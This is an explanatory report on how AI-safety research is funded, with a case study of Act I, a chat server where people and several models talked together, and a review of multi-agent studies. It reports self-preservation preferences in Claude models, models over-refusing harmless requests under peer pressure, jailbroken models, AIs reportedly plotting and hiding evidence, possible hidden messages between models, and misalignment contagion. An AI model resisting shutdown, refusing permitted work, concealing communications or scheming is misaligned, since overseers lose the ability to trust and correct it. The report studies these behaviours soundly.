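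A smaller market for projects serving users of Manifold, the prediction-market site, raised similar doubts. Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, but the best ones had received no investor money beforehand, so an ordinary prize would probably have produced them too. Judging also took longer and was less fun than the staff expected, and they finished the last evaluations a month late.

By spring 2024 Manifund was less excited about certificates and said it still hadn't found a case where they led to better funding decisions. The ACX investors were not yet due to be paid, so this assessment reflects how hard the market was to run more than how well the investors chose. Investors also had to trust that buyers would still exist when the work was done. One of the five buyers, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed.

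### Giving more weight to people with good records

AI Safety Impact Markets, a website later renamed AI Safety GiveWiki, kept the idea of judging results afterwards but rewarded donors with influence instead of money. Donors register their gifts, and the charities can veto any incorrect entries. If the site's evaluators think a project turned out well, its donors get a higher score, and their choices count for more in the site's list of recommended projects.

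Suppose two donors each back a new research group. One has supported three projects that the evaluators liked, while the other has no track record. The first donor's gift moves the group further up the list, and nobody has to appoint that donor as a regrantor. In the S-process, by contrast, funders choose which evaluators to follow.

GiveWiki gathered data from more than 200 donors, and about 50 people with a combined $614,401 to give wanted to use its recommendations. But only 14 users were trying to build a track record, so one evaluator's opinion of one project could change the recommendations considerably. GiveWiki told donors that registering their gifts would probably influence less than 10% of the $614,401. A donor who funds one project that succeeds by luck can also look like a good judge, and it takes years of results to distinguish luck from good judgment.

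Cooper had a related idea during Community Choice and entered it in the round. *Democratising charity evaluations* proposed a site that would pool ordinary donors' assessments and encourage readers to pay for the ones they found useful. The project raised $501 of its $20,000 goal, including a $29 match.

### Reviewing applications in public

In 2026, Makiievskyi funded a $1 million round of grants on a new site, grantmaking.ai. The round offered between $5,000 and $50,000 to projects that reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction or permanent ruin. Most of each application was public, and anyone could comment. The named reviewers were Gavin Leech and Ryan Kidd, both familiar from Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's first regrantors. The site reserved $100,000 of the money for the best commenters to give out as grants.

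The organisers wanted to make small grants that big funders tend to miss. They also hoped that good commenters would build a public record and become grantmakers. If the first round went well, they aimed to give out about $1 million a month.

Public comments can also make people agree too quickly. One reader suggested asking reviewers for their opinions privately, before they saw the discussion, so that early comments and familiar names wouldn't sway them. The organisers had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided against it for this round.

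The deadline for priority review was 13 July, and the first grants went out within days. By early August, Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* account had paid $557,800 to 18 projects and offered another $239,650 to eight more. The 26 grants averaged about $31,000, and seven were for the maximum of $50,000. None was for less than $10,000, though applicants could have asked for $5,000. One grant of $25,000 was for a study of what makes a model's chain of thought faithful, and another of $20,000 paid for freedom-of-information requests about AI risks.

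According to the comments attached to the payments, Leech alone chose six of the grants, and Kidd and Abramovitch together chose another. Commenters may have influenced these choices, but a few experts made them, much as regrantors would. The account had $202,550 left to allocate, more than enough for the commenters' $100,000, but none of the commenters had yet received a budget from it.

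## Which projects get money, and how much of it comes from small donors?

Most of the money goes to a few organisations, and small donors supply little of it. The most detailed evidence comes from Manifund, which lists all 146 grants its regrantors made in the 2025 cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026. The grants went to 88 projects and total about $1.98 million, though Manifund rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

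### What the regrantors funded

Manifund doesn't sort these grants by subject, so each project in the table below is grouped by its title and, for the largest projects, Manifund's one-line description. Each project belongs to only one group. Travel and conference posters count as career support, whatever the research topic. If a project fits two research groups, it goes in the narrower one, so a study of interpretability in multi-agent systems counts as multi-agent work. Evaluations test what models can do or how they behave, and interpretability is the study of how models work internally.

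| Subject | Grants | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other AI safety research | 38 | $522,000 |
| Governance and strategy | 11 | $407,000 |
| Media and public outreach | 25 | $334,000 |
| Training, careers and travel | 23 | $265,000 |
| Forums, venues and advice for donors | 6 | $185,000 |
| Evaluations | 12 | $144,000 |
| Not about AI | 21 | $87,000 |
| Interpretability | 7 | $29,000 |
| Multi-agent work | 3 | $12,000 |

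One or two projects account for most of the money in some categories. Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 of the governance money, and the other four projects in that group shared $42,000. More than half of the media money went to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers, and a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. The largest item under other safety research was $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney. Manifund's description of Lyptus doesn't specify a research subject. If the group belongs under evaluations, the evaluations total would roughly double to $294,000.

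Interpretability received surprisingly little, considering that Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team and gave away more than any other regrantor. About $24,000 of his roughly $450,000 went to projects plainly about interpretability, or $49,000 if you count a hallucination detector and a study of how models pick up hidden traits from training data. He gave $200,000 to Forethought, $60,000 to a fellowship for people who want to blog about AI and $50,000 to a project that advises donors. Nanda wrote that the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", so he may be using his budget more for work that other funders miss than for work in his own speciality.

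Multi-agent research, the area closest to Act I, received less than 1% of the money. Two regrantors gave a total of about $5,000 to Agent Island, an environment where AI agents cooperate and compete. A third gave $7,000 to the study that combined multi-agent work with interpretability.

Austin Chen made 14 of the 21 grants that had no evident connection to AI. They included $5,000 to make more people eligible to donate organs and $400 for a campaign against killing male chicks. The largest of the 21 was $20,000 from Marcus Abramovitch for a YouTube channel about progress studies (research on the causes of scientific and economic progress).

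### Many small grants, a few large ones

The typical grant was small. The median was between $6,000 and $7,000, but most of the money went out in much larger amounts.

| Size of grant | Grants | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under $1,000 | 17 | $8,000 |
| $1,000 to $9,000 | 65 | $249,000 |
| $10,000 to $49,000 | 54 | $881,000 |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 |

The 82 grants under $10,000 made up more than half of all grants but only 13% of the money. Manifund (2025) had described the programme as a way to start early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000 each. Of the grants, 86 were in that range and 54 were smaller. The six larger grants totalled $645,000, almost a third of the money.

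Regrantors also differed in how they spread their money. Ryan Kidd made 38 grants totalling about $215,000, many of them for travel or a small share of a larger appeal. Joel Becker gave about $351,000 in 11 grants, including $38,000 for one person's general career support and $32,000 for another's three-month move into AI safety. A researcher who needs $2,000 for a conference would probably do better with someone like Kidd, while Becker's approach suits someone who needs several months' pay.

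Of the 88 projects, 63 had money from only one regrantor, so most applicants needed to convince just one person with a budget.

### Who else paid

For the eight projects that received the most regrantor money, Manifund also gives the total raised on its site.

| Project | From regrantors | Total raised | Regrantors' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forethought | $365,000 | $365,000 | 100% |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | $150,000 | 100% |
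| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | $238,000 | 57% |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | $135,000 | 85% |
| Film on gradual loss of control | $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | $98,000 | 99% |
| Research on acausal interactions | $80,000 | $80,000 | 100% |
| Asterisk blogging fellowship | $70,000 | $70,000 | 100% |

(Acausal interactions are ones in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other still take account of what the other would do.)

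Together, the eight projects raised about $1.24 million, and regrantors provided 90% of it. Almost all the money from other donors went to Lightcone and to Apart Research, which helps newcomers in many countries produce their first AI safety research. The remaining six projects raised $863,000, including about $1,000 from people who weren't regrantors.

These figures overstate the regrantors' importance because the list includes only projects that regrantors funded. A project that raised $60,000 from three hundred people giving $200 each, with no regrantor's support, wouldn't appear in Manifund's record of regrants. A regrantor who covers the whole request also leaves nothing for others to fund, so the lack of small gifts to Lyptus doesn't mean that small donors would have turned it down.

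Manifund is only one source of money for the larger organisations. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million, so the $365,000 Forethought received from regrantors would have covered less than a tenth of that.

Apart's campaign was closer to an ordinary public appeal. It warned that its funding would end in June 2025 and asked for urgent help. Richard Ngo gave $100,000, about three-quarters of what it raised on Manifund. Kidd gave $10,000, Gavin Leech $5,000 and Nuño Sempere $50. Everyone else gave about $20,000 in total. Leech commented that several similar programmes for newcomers also struggled to get money from institutions.

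Lightcone Infrastructure has the most support from small donors of the eight projects, but less than the table suggests. It had raised $82,005 on its Manifund page by about spring 2025, before the cycle's first regrant to it. That amount and the regrantors' $135,000 make up about $217,000 of its total, leaving about $21,000 from anyone else during the cycle. The earlier $82,005 wasn't all small donors' own money either, as it appears to include Lightcone's match from the EA Community Choice round and gifts that participants made with the round's money.

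Twenty of the early donors left comments on the page. They gave between $10 and $5,000, and half gave $200 or less. Many thanked Lightcone for something they used. Chen estimated that the LessWrong forum and Lightcone's venue were worth about $200 a month to him, so he gave $5,000 to cover roughly two years. Nanda gave $50 because he had benefited from Lightcone's work, though he wasn't sure that more money for it would do much good. One $20 donor said they had received far more value than that but wanted to show others that tiny donations were fine.

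That kind of support is hard for an independent researcher to get because someone proposing a new study usually has no users, unlike a forum with thousands of regular readers who know what they would lose if it closed.

Projects with an audience are the most likely to be funded mainly by small donations. Doom Debates, a show about the risk of human extinction from AI, has Manifund as its fiscal sponsor. Shapira calls the show "almost 100% viewer-supported" in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, but a few wealthy viewers could be giving most of the money. Act I probably had many donors too, since it received the second-largest match in Community Choice under a rule that favours broad support. Manifund's first public donors, in 2023, gave roughly $2,400 each on average, more than the word "crowdfunding" suggests.

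### What Lightcone and MIRI raised themselves

Larger organisations can also appeal to the public on their own websites, where they reach more people. In December 2025, the nonprofit MIRI ran its first fundraising drive in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the drive raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million, bringing the total to $3.4 million.

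The average gift was about $5,150. The 155 returning donors averaged around $7,200 and the 195 new ones about $3,500. More than 70% of the money arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on 31 December, the last day to qualify for the match and the end of the American tax year.

Two donors then gave about seven times what the 350 earlier donors had given. In January, an anonymous donor offered the $2.9 million that the public drive still needed to reach the $6 million goal, so the drive may have helped to bring in that gift. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million.

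MIRI says that about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. If the other 300 donors gave an average of $1,000 each, which is only a guess, they gave $300,000 in total. That would be a sixth of the money that individuals gave in the drive, but less than 2% of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the drive and the two later gifts.

Little of this money was for the kind of technical research MIRI used to do. MIRI (2025) explained in its appeal that it had moved from that work to warning the public about the race towards superintelligent AI. Its 2015 summer drive, which paid for technical research, raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of $2,400. Ten years later, MIRI had about a third more donors, and the average gift was twice as large, not adjusted for inflation.

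Lightcone Infrastructure sought $2 million for 2026 and said it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its campaign, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had taken in $1,457,155 by June 2026. That figure probably excludes gifts made through other channels, such as a total of $125,000 from three Manifund regrantors in December and January. One of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that Lightcone found it harder than most to get money from the usual funders.

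The fundraising page doesn't give the number of donors, but LessWrong has a public list of people who have supported Lightcone over the years. The 73 donors on it gave a total of about $4.43 million. Cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $1 million, and Vitalik Buterin, one of the inventors of quadratic funding, gave $993,000. Their gifts make up 45% of the total. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave $290,750. The 11 donors who gave at least $100,000 account for 80% of the money, and the 40 who gave less than $10,000 account for under 4%.

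The list includes another 27 people and companies as having given at least $5,000, without exact amounts. It leaves out most small donors, because people can add themselves only once they have given about $1,000. The missing small gifts are unlikely to change the totals much. Even if a thousand more people had each given $200, they would have added $200,000, about 4% of the larger total.

Pooled funds seem to attract many more small donors. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund covers AI and other technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. That is slightly less money than MIRI's 350 donors gave, but from six times as many people. A few very large gifts could be raising that average, as they do at Lightcone. Still, over two thousand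 people gave when somebody else chose the projects, and many of them might not have if they had been asked to judge each project themselves.

### Crowdfunding in other sciences

Small research projects outside AI have raised money from the public for longer. *Crowdfunding scientific research* (Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi, 2019) examined all 725 campaigns on Experiment.com, the largest website devoted to crowdfunding research, from its launch in May 2012 until August 2015. The site's rule is stricter than Manifund's because the minimum is always the full target. Scientists usually have 30 to 45 days to reach the target and get nothing if they fall short (World Economic Forum, 2019).

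These campaigns were started by 1,148 people, and about two-thirds of the campaigns had a single organiser. Students made up 44% of the organisers, according to VoxEU's *Crowdfunding money for research levels the playing field*. Slightly more than half of these students were undergraduates or master's students, and the rest were doing PhDs. About a quarter of the organisers were professors, and 6% were postdoctoral researchers.

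Students and other junior researchers were more likely to reach their targets than senior scientists, roughly the reverse of what one would expect with ordinary research grants. ESMT Berlin, where Sauermann worked, reports success rates of 57% for women and 43% for men. Since most of the organisers were men, the overall rate was probably a little under half.

These are correlations, and some may have simple explanations. Sauermann and colleagues found that the projects were small by the standards of research grants. If students asked for less than professors did, their targets would have been easier to reach, even if donors didn't care who was asking. Younger researchers may also have put more effort into their campaigns because they had fewer other sources of funding.

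It isn't clear how well these results apply to AI safety. Someone with no training in biology can see the appeal of studying an endangered animal, but it's much harder to judge whether a new method for auditing language models is worth $5,000. The campaigns also ended in 2015, before Manifund existed, and a student on Experiment.com couldn't count on a regrantor to cover a shortfall. Still, the results suggest that junior researchers can raise money in public, at least for small projects. Small requests take up little of the regrantors' money on Manifund. Regrantors there spent $257,000 on grants under $10,000, which is about what 370 people would provide if each gave as much as the average donor to Longview's fund.

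## What was Act I, and who paid for it?

Act I was an invitation-only chat server where 20 to 30 people talked with several AI models at once. A pseudonymous researcher, ampdot, ran it and sought funding on Manifund in August 2024. Unlike most people who propose a new study, ampdot already had an audience, made up of the people on the server and many more who followed its strangest conversations on Twitter. The project raised roughly $68,000. Only a handful of the grants that Manifund's regrantors made in the 2025 cycle were larger.

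### How the server worked

In an ordinary test of a language model, a researcher asks it prepared questions, usually each in a new conversation. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it can't show how the model behaves in a group conversation with several people and other models. Ampdot found such tests contrived and expected that AI systems with different owners would soon interact in ordinary settings, sometimes with no person present.

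Act I ran on Discord, a group-chat service that the project's human members already used to discuss language models. Any person or model could speak at any time, start a conversation, choose whom to answer, or drop out. Several could write at once. Ampdot described people and AIs as equal members, but people still decided which AIs took part. When the server reached Discord's limit of 50 bots, ampdot began removing the inactive ones.

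The models included Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 405B Instruct. Act I also had Hermes 3, another version of Llama 405B, a week before its public release.

Other members were characters, most of which ran on a base model. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. It hasn't had the further training that turns a model like Claude into an assistant, so it doesn't consistently answer questions or decline requests. If it receives a transcript in which François Arago, a nineteenth-century French scientist, is about to speak, it writes something Arago might say. Arago was one of Act I's characters and ran on the base version of Llama 405B. At least two other characters ran on Claude 3 Opus, so members with different names could share the same model.

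According to ampdot, Act I's members were the same community as the Cyborgism group. *Cyborgism*, a post of the same name, proposes speeding up alignment research with AI tools that strengthen human judgement instead of replacing it. The most active human member was janus, who wrote *Simulators*, a well-known essay on language models, under that pseudonym. Ampdot had previously run a commercial lab with four employees, which built a forerunner of Chapter II, the software behind most of Act I's bots. Ampdot had completed the first phase of the MATS training programme in winter 2022, and changed the description "alum" to "trainee" after MATS objected to using "alum" for someone who hadn't finished.

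### What the members saw

Ampdot's appeal listed three kinds of behaviour that members had noticed.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to go along with something, other models in the conversation would start declining too. But some "jailbroken" models, whose usual restrictions members had bypassed, apparently became more resistant to refusals after watching Sonnet and reflecting on what it did.

Models also took on each other's personalities. Base models picked up Sonnet's refusals, for example, and Gemini picked up habits from the base models.

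The oddest report was that members running on the same model, especially Claude 3 Opus, came to describe themselves as a single agent with a shared consciousness and shared intentions. They did this even though they had different names and instructions, and nobody had told them they were the same model.

The appeal also linked to individual episodes. In one, Llama 405B Instruct produced what looked like random junk and then recovered on its own. Ampdot thought the junk might contain hidden messages, because other models seemed able to interpret it. In another, the Arago character asked Opus to help make Llama coherent again. Sonnet once tried to moderate a debate between Llama and a base model's imitation of Opus.

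All of this evidence comes from transcripts that members picked because they were interesting. The appeal gave no figures for how often any of these things happened. This matters most for the refusals, because ampdot reported effects in opposite directions. Without counts, nobody can tell whether a refusing model usually makes the other models in a conversation more or less cautious.

Act I also had no controls. If Sonnet refused a request and Gemini then refused it too, Gemini may have copied Sonnet, or it may have refused anyway. To find out, a researcher could make two copies of the conversation, replace Sonnet's refusal in one with a willing answer, and have Gemini reply to each copy 100 times. If Gemini refused 40 times after the refusal and 10 times after the willing answer, Sonnet's refusal would explain the difference. Some copying is almost certain in base models, because their task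 is to continue the text they are given, and a transcript full of refusals makes another refusal likely.

The shared identity of the Opus characters is harder to explain away, but they could read each other's messages and may have recognised a familiar style. People in the channel could also have hinted at the answer. A simple check on the junk text would be to show it to fresh copies of several models and see whether they all find the same message.

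Such checks require a record of the text each model received before it responded. Ampdot wanted to build one and expected it to produce 15 to 45 gigabytes of logs a day, but this was among the things that more funding was supposed to pay for.

The observations still have some value. Researchers would only design a test for refusals that spread between models if they already suspected that this happens, and free conversation is a good way to form such suspicions. Ampdot also warned that the behaviours might not carry over to the next generation of models, or that developers of multi-agent systems might already be training them away.

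### What ampdot needed the money for

When the appeal opened, ampdot was relying on friends for food and housing and owed $3,000 on a credit card, due on 14 September. Tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, cost about $1,500 a month. This was more than half of ampdot's budget, even though Anthropic and OpenAI gave ampdot free access to their models.

Group chats use tokens quickly because a model has to reread the recent conversation each time it replies. If each reply requires the last 400 messages, at 50 tokens a message, the model has to read 20,000 tokens every time. At 500 replies a day, the server would use 300 million tokens a month, which costs $1,500 at $5 per million. Ampdot's own figure was "hundreds of millions", with three or four people typically active for hours each day. AIs weren't left talking to each other unattended, which would have cost far more.

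The formal funding goal started at $5,000. When pledges had almost reached that amount, Austin Chen suggested raising the goal to $10,000, and ampdot later set it at $15,000. The appeal also explained what larger totals would make possible.

| Total raised | What it would allow |
|---:|---|
| $3,000 | Keep Act I running after 14 September |
| $6,000 | Cover ampdot's living costs for the next month |
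| $10,000 | Support more human and AI members |
| $30,000 | Rent graphics processors for experiments inside the models |
| $60,000 | Buy graphics processors to run the Llama 405B base model |

The first two steps were for the ordinary costs of an independent researcher. The $30,000 step would have made Act I a more technical project. Ampdot wanted to try control vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into parts people can interpret. These experiments could have helped explain what members were seeing in the chat.

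The last step looks ambitious for the price. Llama 405B's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, the precision Act I was using. Holding them would take at least 34 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, plus the machines to house the cards.

Ampdot had already applied to a conventional funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays for research on cooperation involving AI systems, and been rejected. The foundation's reasons aren't public, though Chris Leong, commenting on the appeal, thought it leaned towards academic work. Ampdot planned to apply again in October. According to the appeal, the project had no other funding. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts later gave ampdot a large holding of a token, and ampdot's sales of it drew complaints.

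### Who gave, and why

Ampdot withdrew $64,822 from Manifund, nearly all of it within several months of the appeal. If Manifund kept its usual 5%, the project raised a little over $68,000. The EA Community Choice matching pool supplied $14,830, which leaves about $53,000 from donors.

Individual gifts ranged at least from $10 to $3,200, the amount Scott Viteri gave. Shear, whose account links to the Twitter profile of Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, gave $2,500 and left no comment. Jazear Brooks gave $1,250 in two parts, and Antra Tessera gave $1,000. Theo, who was interested in building AI characters from anthropological data, gave $10. The median among these five and six others described below was $500. The eleven gave $10,657 in total, only about a fifth of all donations, so a few much larger gifts could still account for a large part of the rest.

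Act I received about 60% as much matching money as Lightcone Infrastructure. The match grew with the square of support, so if gifts to the two projects were of similar size, Act I had nearly four-fifths as many donors as Lightcone, whose forum has thousands of regular readers.

Some of this money may have come from allowances that Community Choice participants received and could only give away. But Shear and Tessera each gave more than the largest allowance, $800, and deposited exactly what they gave. They could have spent that money on anything, so their gifts are stronger evidence of how much they valued the project than gifts from an allowance would be.

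About sixty people commented on the appeal, and several were already involved. Textural Being, a member of the server who gave $486 in three parts, had learned a lot from talking to the models and watching others do so. Theia Vogel, who gave $111, considered the server one of the best places to explore how models behave. Viteri's connection to the community was older. *Cyborgism* thanks him in its acknowledgements for "valuable conversations", and also thanks Garrett Baker, another Act I member who commented in support.

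Some donors agreed with ampdot's criticism of ordinary tests. Josh Whiton, who gave $500, wrote that AI must eventually cope with "a raucous milieu" as well as isolated interviews. Mona, who gave $100, wanted research to reflect a future in which AIs enter people's lives as equals. Viteri imagined an alien looking at alignment research and asking, "Have you tried treating the AI well?" More ambitiously, he argued that if training data matters more than a model's design, a place where supportive people and models talk to each other could be a good place to raise a sociable AI.

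Other donors had personal reasons or were enjoying themselves. A donor called cat, who has dissociative identity disorder, gave $500 and saw something familiar in how the models behaved. One $1,000 donor felt they were witnessing "a birth of a new world". Teo Ionita thought the server generated too much good content not to support, and kishin wanted to watch the AIs' conversations live. When the total was close to $11,111, a donor called noah apologised for spoiling the number.

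Few of these donors seem to have assessed Act I as a grantmaker would, by asking what it would find out and how anyone would know. They gave because they were learning from it, liked it or shared its view of AI. A committee that funds academic research would have had to disregard most of those reasons, which may help explain why the crowd was more generous than the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### The argument over matching

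Act I almost missed the matching money. When pledges were close to the first goal of $5,000, Chen told ampdot that Manifund would be happy to support the work as technical AI safety research. But Chen doubted that it belonged in Community Choice, a round for projects that help people take part in effective altruism, and removed it.

Ampdot replied that Act I built a community as well as studying models, and that it brought anonymous Twitter users and independent developers, some of them very skilled at manipulating language models, into closer contact with AI safety ideas. Chen found this hard to assess because the server was closed to outsiders, and asked for evidence of ampdot's earlier work with communities. Ampdot answered that two new participants were joining each day and that Act I was about the size of a small hackathon run by Apart Research.

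The comparison was a good one, because Manifund had named Apart's hackathons among the projects it hoped to fund. It also defined eligibility very loosely, so anything that helped people learn about effective altruism, meet others in the movement or do more good could qualify. Chen put Act I back in the round, explaining that it had first seemed like a research study, but much of it was people talking to each other. Textural Being then added a testimonial, which Chen had described as useful but no longer necessary.

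Letting Act I in was reasonable under such broad rules, though the decision relied on ampdot's account of a server that Chen hadn't seen. The decision also affected every other project in the round, because the pool was fixed and Act I received 15% of the money paid out. If Manifund had kept it out and nobody had changed their other gifts, each remaining project would have received about 18% more in matching funds, and Lightcone's match would have been about $29,000 instead of $24,628.

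### What donors got to read

Several supporters wanted better accounts of the research. Ivan Vendrov called it one of the most interesting lines of work and doubted that existing institutions would do it well. But he found it hard to follow and asked for write-ups as good as *Simulators*. Lun, a donor, asked whether more money would lead to more public results, or whether free access to models came with rules against disclosure. Brooks asked for a conversation about the research.

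Ampdot told Lun that the only such restriction was on the base version of GPT-4, which Act I wasn't using. Ampdot was instead running into limits on how fast providers would serve the models, and the software was having trouble keeping up as the server grew. Ampdot told Vendrov that patterns would become clearer with time, and hoped to pay someone to help members distil them. In other comments, ampdot put the cost of getting a collaborator started at $2,500 to $4,000.

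The appeal had listed failing to share what members learned as one of the main risks, and that seems to be largely what happened. Act I doesn't appear to have produced a paper or a systematic report. Its findings reached the public mostly as excerpts on Twitter. Ampdot pointed to two posts, with 240,000 and 120,000 views, as examples of public education. One announced that AIs were developing their own culture. The other described AIs that had plotted a revolution on Discord, lost their nerve and tried to hide the evidence. Posts like these reach far more people than most research does, but they do little to help readers tell whether a model is planning something or improvising a scene from familiar science fiction. In November 2026, more than two years after the appeal, a newcomer called Travis Raveling asked what had emerged from Act I and offered to help with write-ups.

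Some people from Act I went on to publish more formal work. Janus and Tessera founded Anima Labs, a research charity in San Francisco, in 2025. For its *Still Alive* project, Anima interviewed 14 Claude models about the prospect of their own retirement and published all 630 transcripts. *Still Alive* reports that every current Claude model expressed a preference for continuing to exist, and that this held across interviewers with very different attitudes. Another project, *Latent Affect*, found similar internal patterns for emotions in four open-source models. Anima has its own donors and doesn't list Act I among its projects, so these results can't be credited to Act I's donors. At most, Act I helped bring the founders together. Tessera's comment on the appeal had mentioned possible "opportunities for collaboration".

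Two other donors, Vogel and Viteri, later raised money on Manifund for their own research. Vogel did so after the regrantor Joel Becker suggested it, and Viteri sought funding to train language models to direct their attention more like people do. In a 2025 comment, Viteri also mentioned Chen's plan to create a space like Act I at Mox, the AI events venue.

Anima Labs has also built *ChapterX*, a tool for the kind of research that Act I did. It puts language models into Discord conversations with several people, as Act I's Chapter II did, though Anima doesn't say whether the two are related. ChapterX saves the exact text each model received before each reply, so a researcher can go back to the moment before a refusal, change one message and run the conversation again.

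## Has other research borne out what Act I reported?

Other research has partly borne out what Act I reported. In controlled studies from 2025 and 2026, models picked up safety judgements, answers and conversational roles from one another. But none of the studies described here tested whether one model's refusal makes another model refuse, and the evidence that copies of a model recognise each other is weak.

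### Do refusals and other habits spread?

The closest test used safety judgements instead of refusals. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) to label items from six datasets as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading short scripted opinions attributed to six peers. In the control condition, all six peers abstained.

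When the peers contradicted the verdict a model had given in the control condition, the model switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. For example, all six models at first accepted a question about how to gut a fish, then called it unsafe after the peers did.

This fits half of what ampdot reported. Caution spread easily, but permissiveness mostly didn't, although one of the six models readily followed the peers toward both. The experiment doesn't address ampdot's other observation, that some jailbroken models became more resistant to refusals after watching Sonnet.

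Hu and Qu's results also suggest roughly how much one cautious member might matter. A single peer wrongly saying "unsafe" made models about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" verdict, and with six such peers, they abandoned it 96% of the time.

Calling a request unsafe isn't the same as refusing it, though, and five of the six models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, against 405 billion for Act I's largest Llama models. Models judging alone flagged 36% of harmless items on average, but they flagged 57% in the control condition, when Hu and Qu asked again with six silent peers present. Models can evidently become more cautious even without an answer to copy, so a refusal that follows Sonnet's in a transcript may not have been caused by it.

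Models conform less on questions with a clear right answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models nine tasks, including school science and logic puzzles, and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials. Asking them to reason first cut the rate to 6.7%.

Writing style spreads too, but the effect can be tiny. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes 448 trials with a preregistered design. A feed of other agents' posts, ranked by likes, made the agents' final wording more alike by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't find that the feed took over the agents' opinions in general.

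*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) comes closer to showing a change of character. In the study, agents played repeated three-player games that rewarded exploiting the others. They became more antisocial after playing, especially against malicious opponents, and repeating their instructions often made this worse. However, a game that rewards exploitation may encourage it even if no agent copies another, and Act I had no such rewards.

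### Do models take on each other's personas?

This claim has the best support of the three. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave agents roles and had them talk to each other in more than 2,500 conversations, across three settings involving transactions and one involving advice. They looked for agents that dropped their own role and mirrored their partner's, as when an agent acting for a buyer starts to talk like the seller.

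This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Advanced reasoning models still did it 32.8% of the time, and more reasoning effort didn't help. The problem appeared as conversations grew longer, starting at about seven agent turns.

Act I's rate of echoing could have been higher or lower than the one Shekkizhar and colleagues found. Its conversations could go on for hours, which would have left plenty of time for echoing. But Act I always included people, who Shekkizhar and colleagues think normally steady a conversation, while the agents in their study had no people to talk to.

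Some mirroring may come from how the software presents earlier messages to each model. *SPASM* (2026), which proposes a method for simulating dialogues between agents with stable personas, reports frequent role failures when the software simply joins the messages together. A model that receives a long script without a clear sign of which lines are its own may well continue in another speaker's voice.

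Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that poor design doesn't fully explain echoing, but they reduced it to 9% by having agents use structured responses at selected points. Act I's base models continued transcripts with many speakers. If Gemini or a base model seemed to borrow a personality there, the way Chapter II presented the conversation could have contributed.

### Do copies of a model side with each other?

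Act I's Opus characters had different names, and nobody had told them that they shared a model. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that kind of information matters. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, from up to five open-weight model families, had to elect a leader or vote members out. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

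The researchers told some groups which family each agent belonged to, gave others shuffled labels and told the rest nothing. They then looked for cliques of agents that tended to agree, and scored how well the cliques matched the families. A score near 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match. These are the average scores for groups of nine, with three agents from each of three families:

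| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---:|---:|
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True labels | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled labels, cliques compared with the labels | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled labels, cliques compared with the real families | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The cliques followed the labels even when the labels were false. Colour labels such as teal and coral also produced cliques, but without labels, none of the 12 experiments did. With or without labels, models could predict messages from their own family slightly better than other messages. This gave them a cue for recognising their own family, but it didn't lead them to form cliques.

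When Soffer and colleagues did reveal the peers' model families, they found only a weak preference for a model's own family. Models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own family, compared with 13.3% when the peers had no labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Labeling the peers as another family had a clearer effect, lowering the rate to 6.9%. When the models reasoned first, most of the effects of group identity disappeared.

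Agent Island, which sought money on Manifund, provides the best evidence on the other side. It is a game modelled on the television series *Survivor*. Seven models with anonymised names talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose a winner from the last two. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) analysed 999 games among 49 models, including the final votes when the two finalists came from different companies. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company. The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, but only 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, which could have been due to chance.

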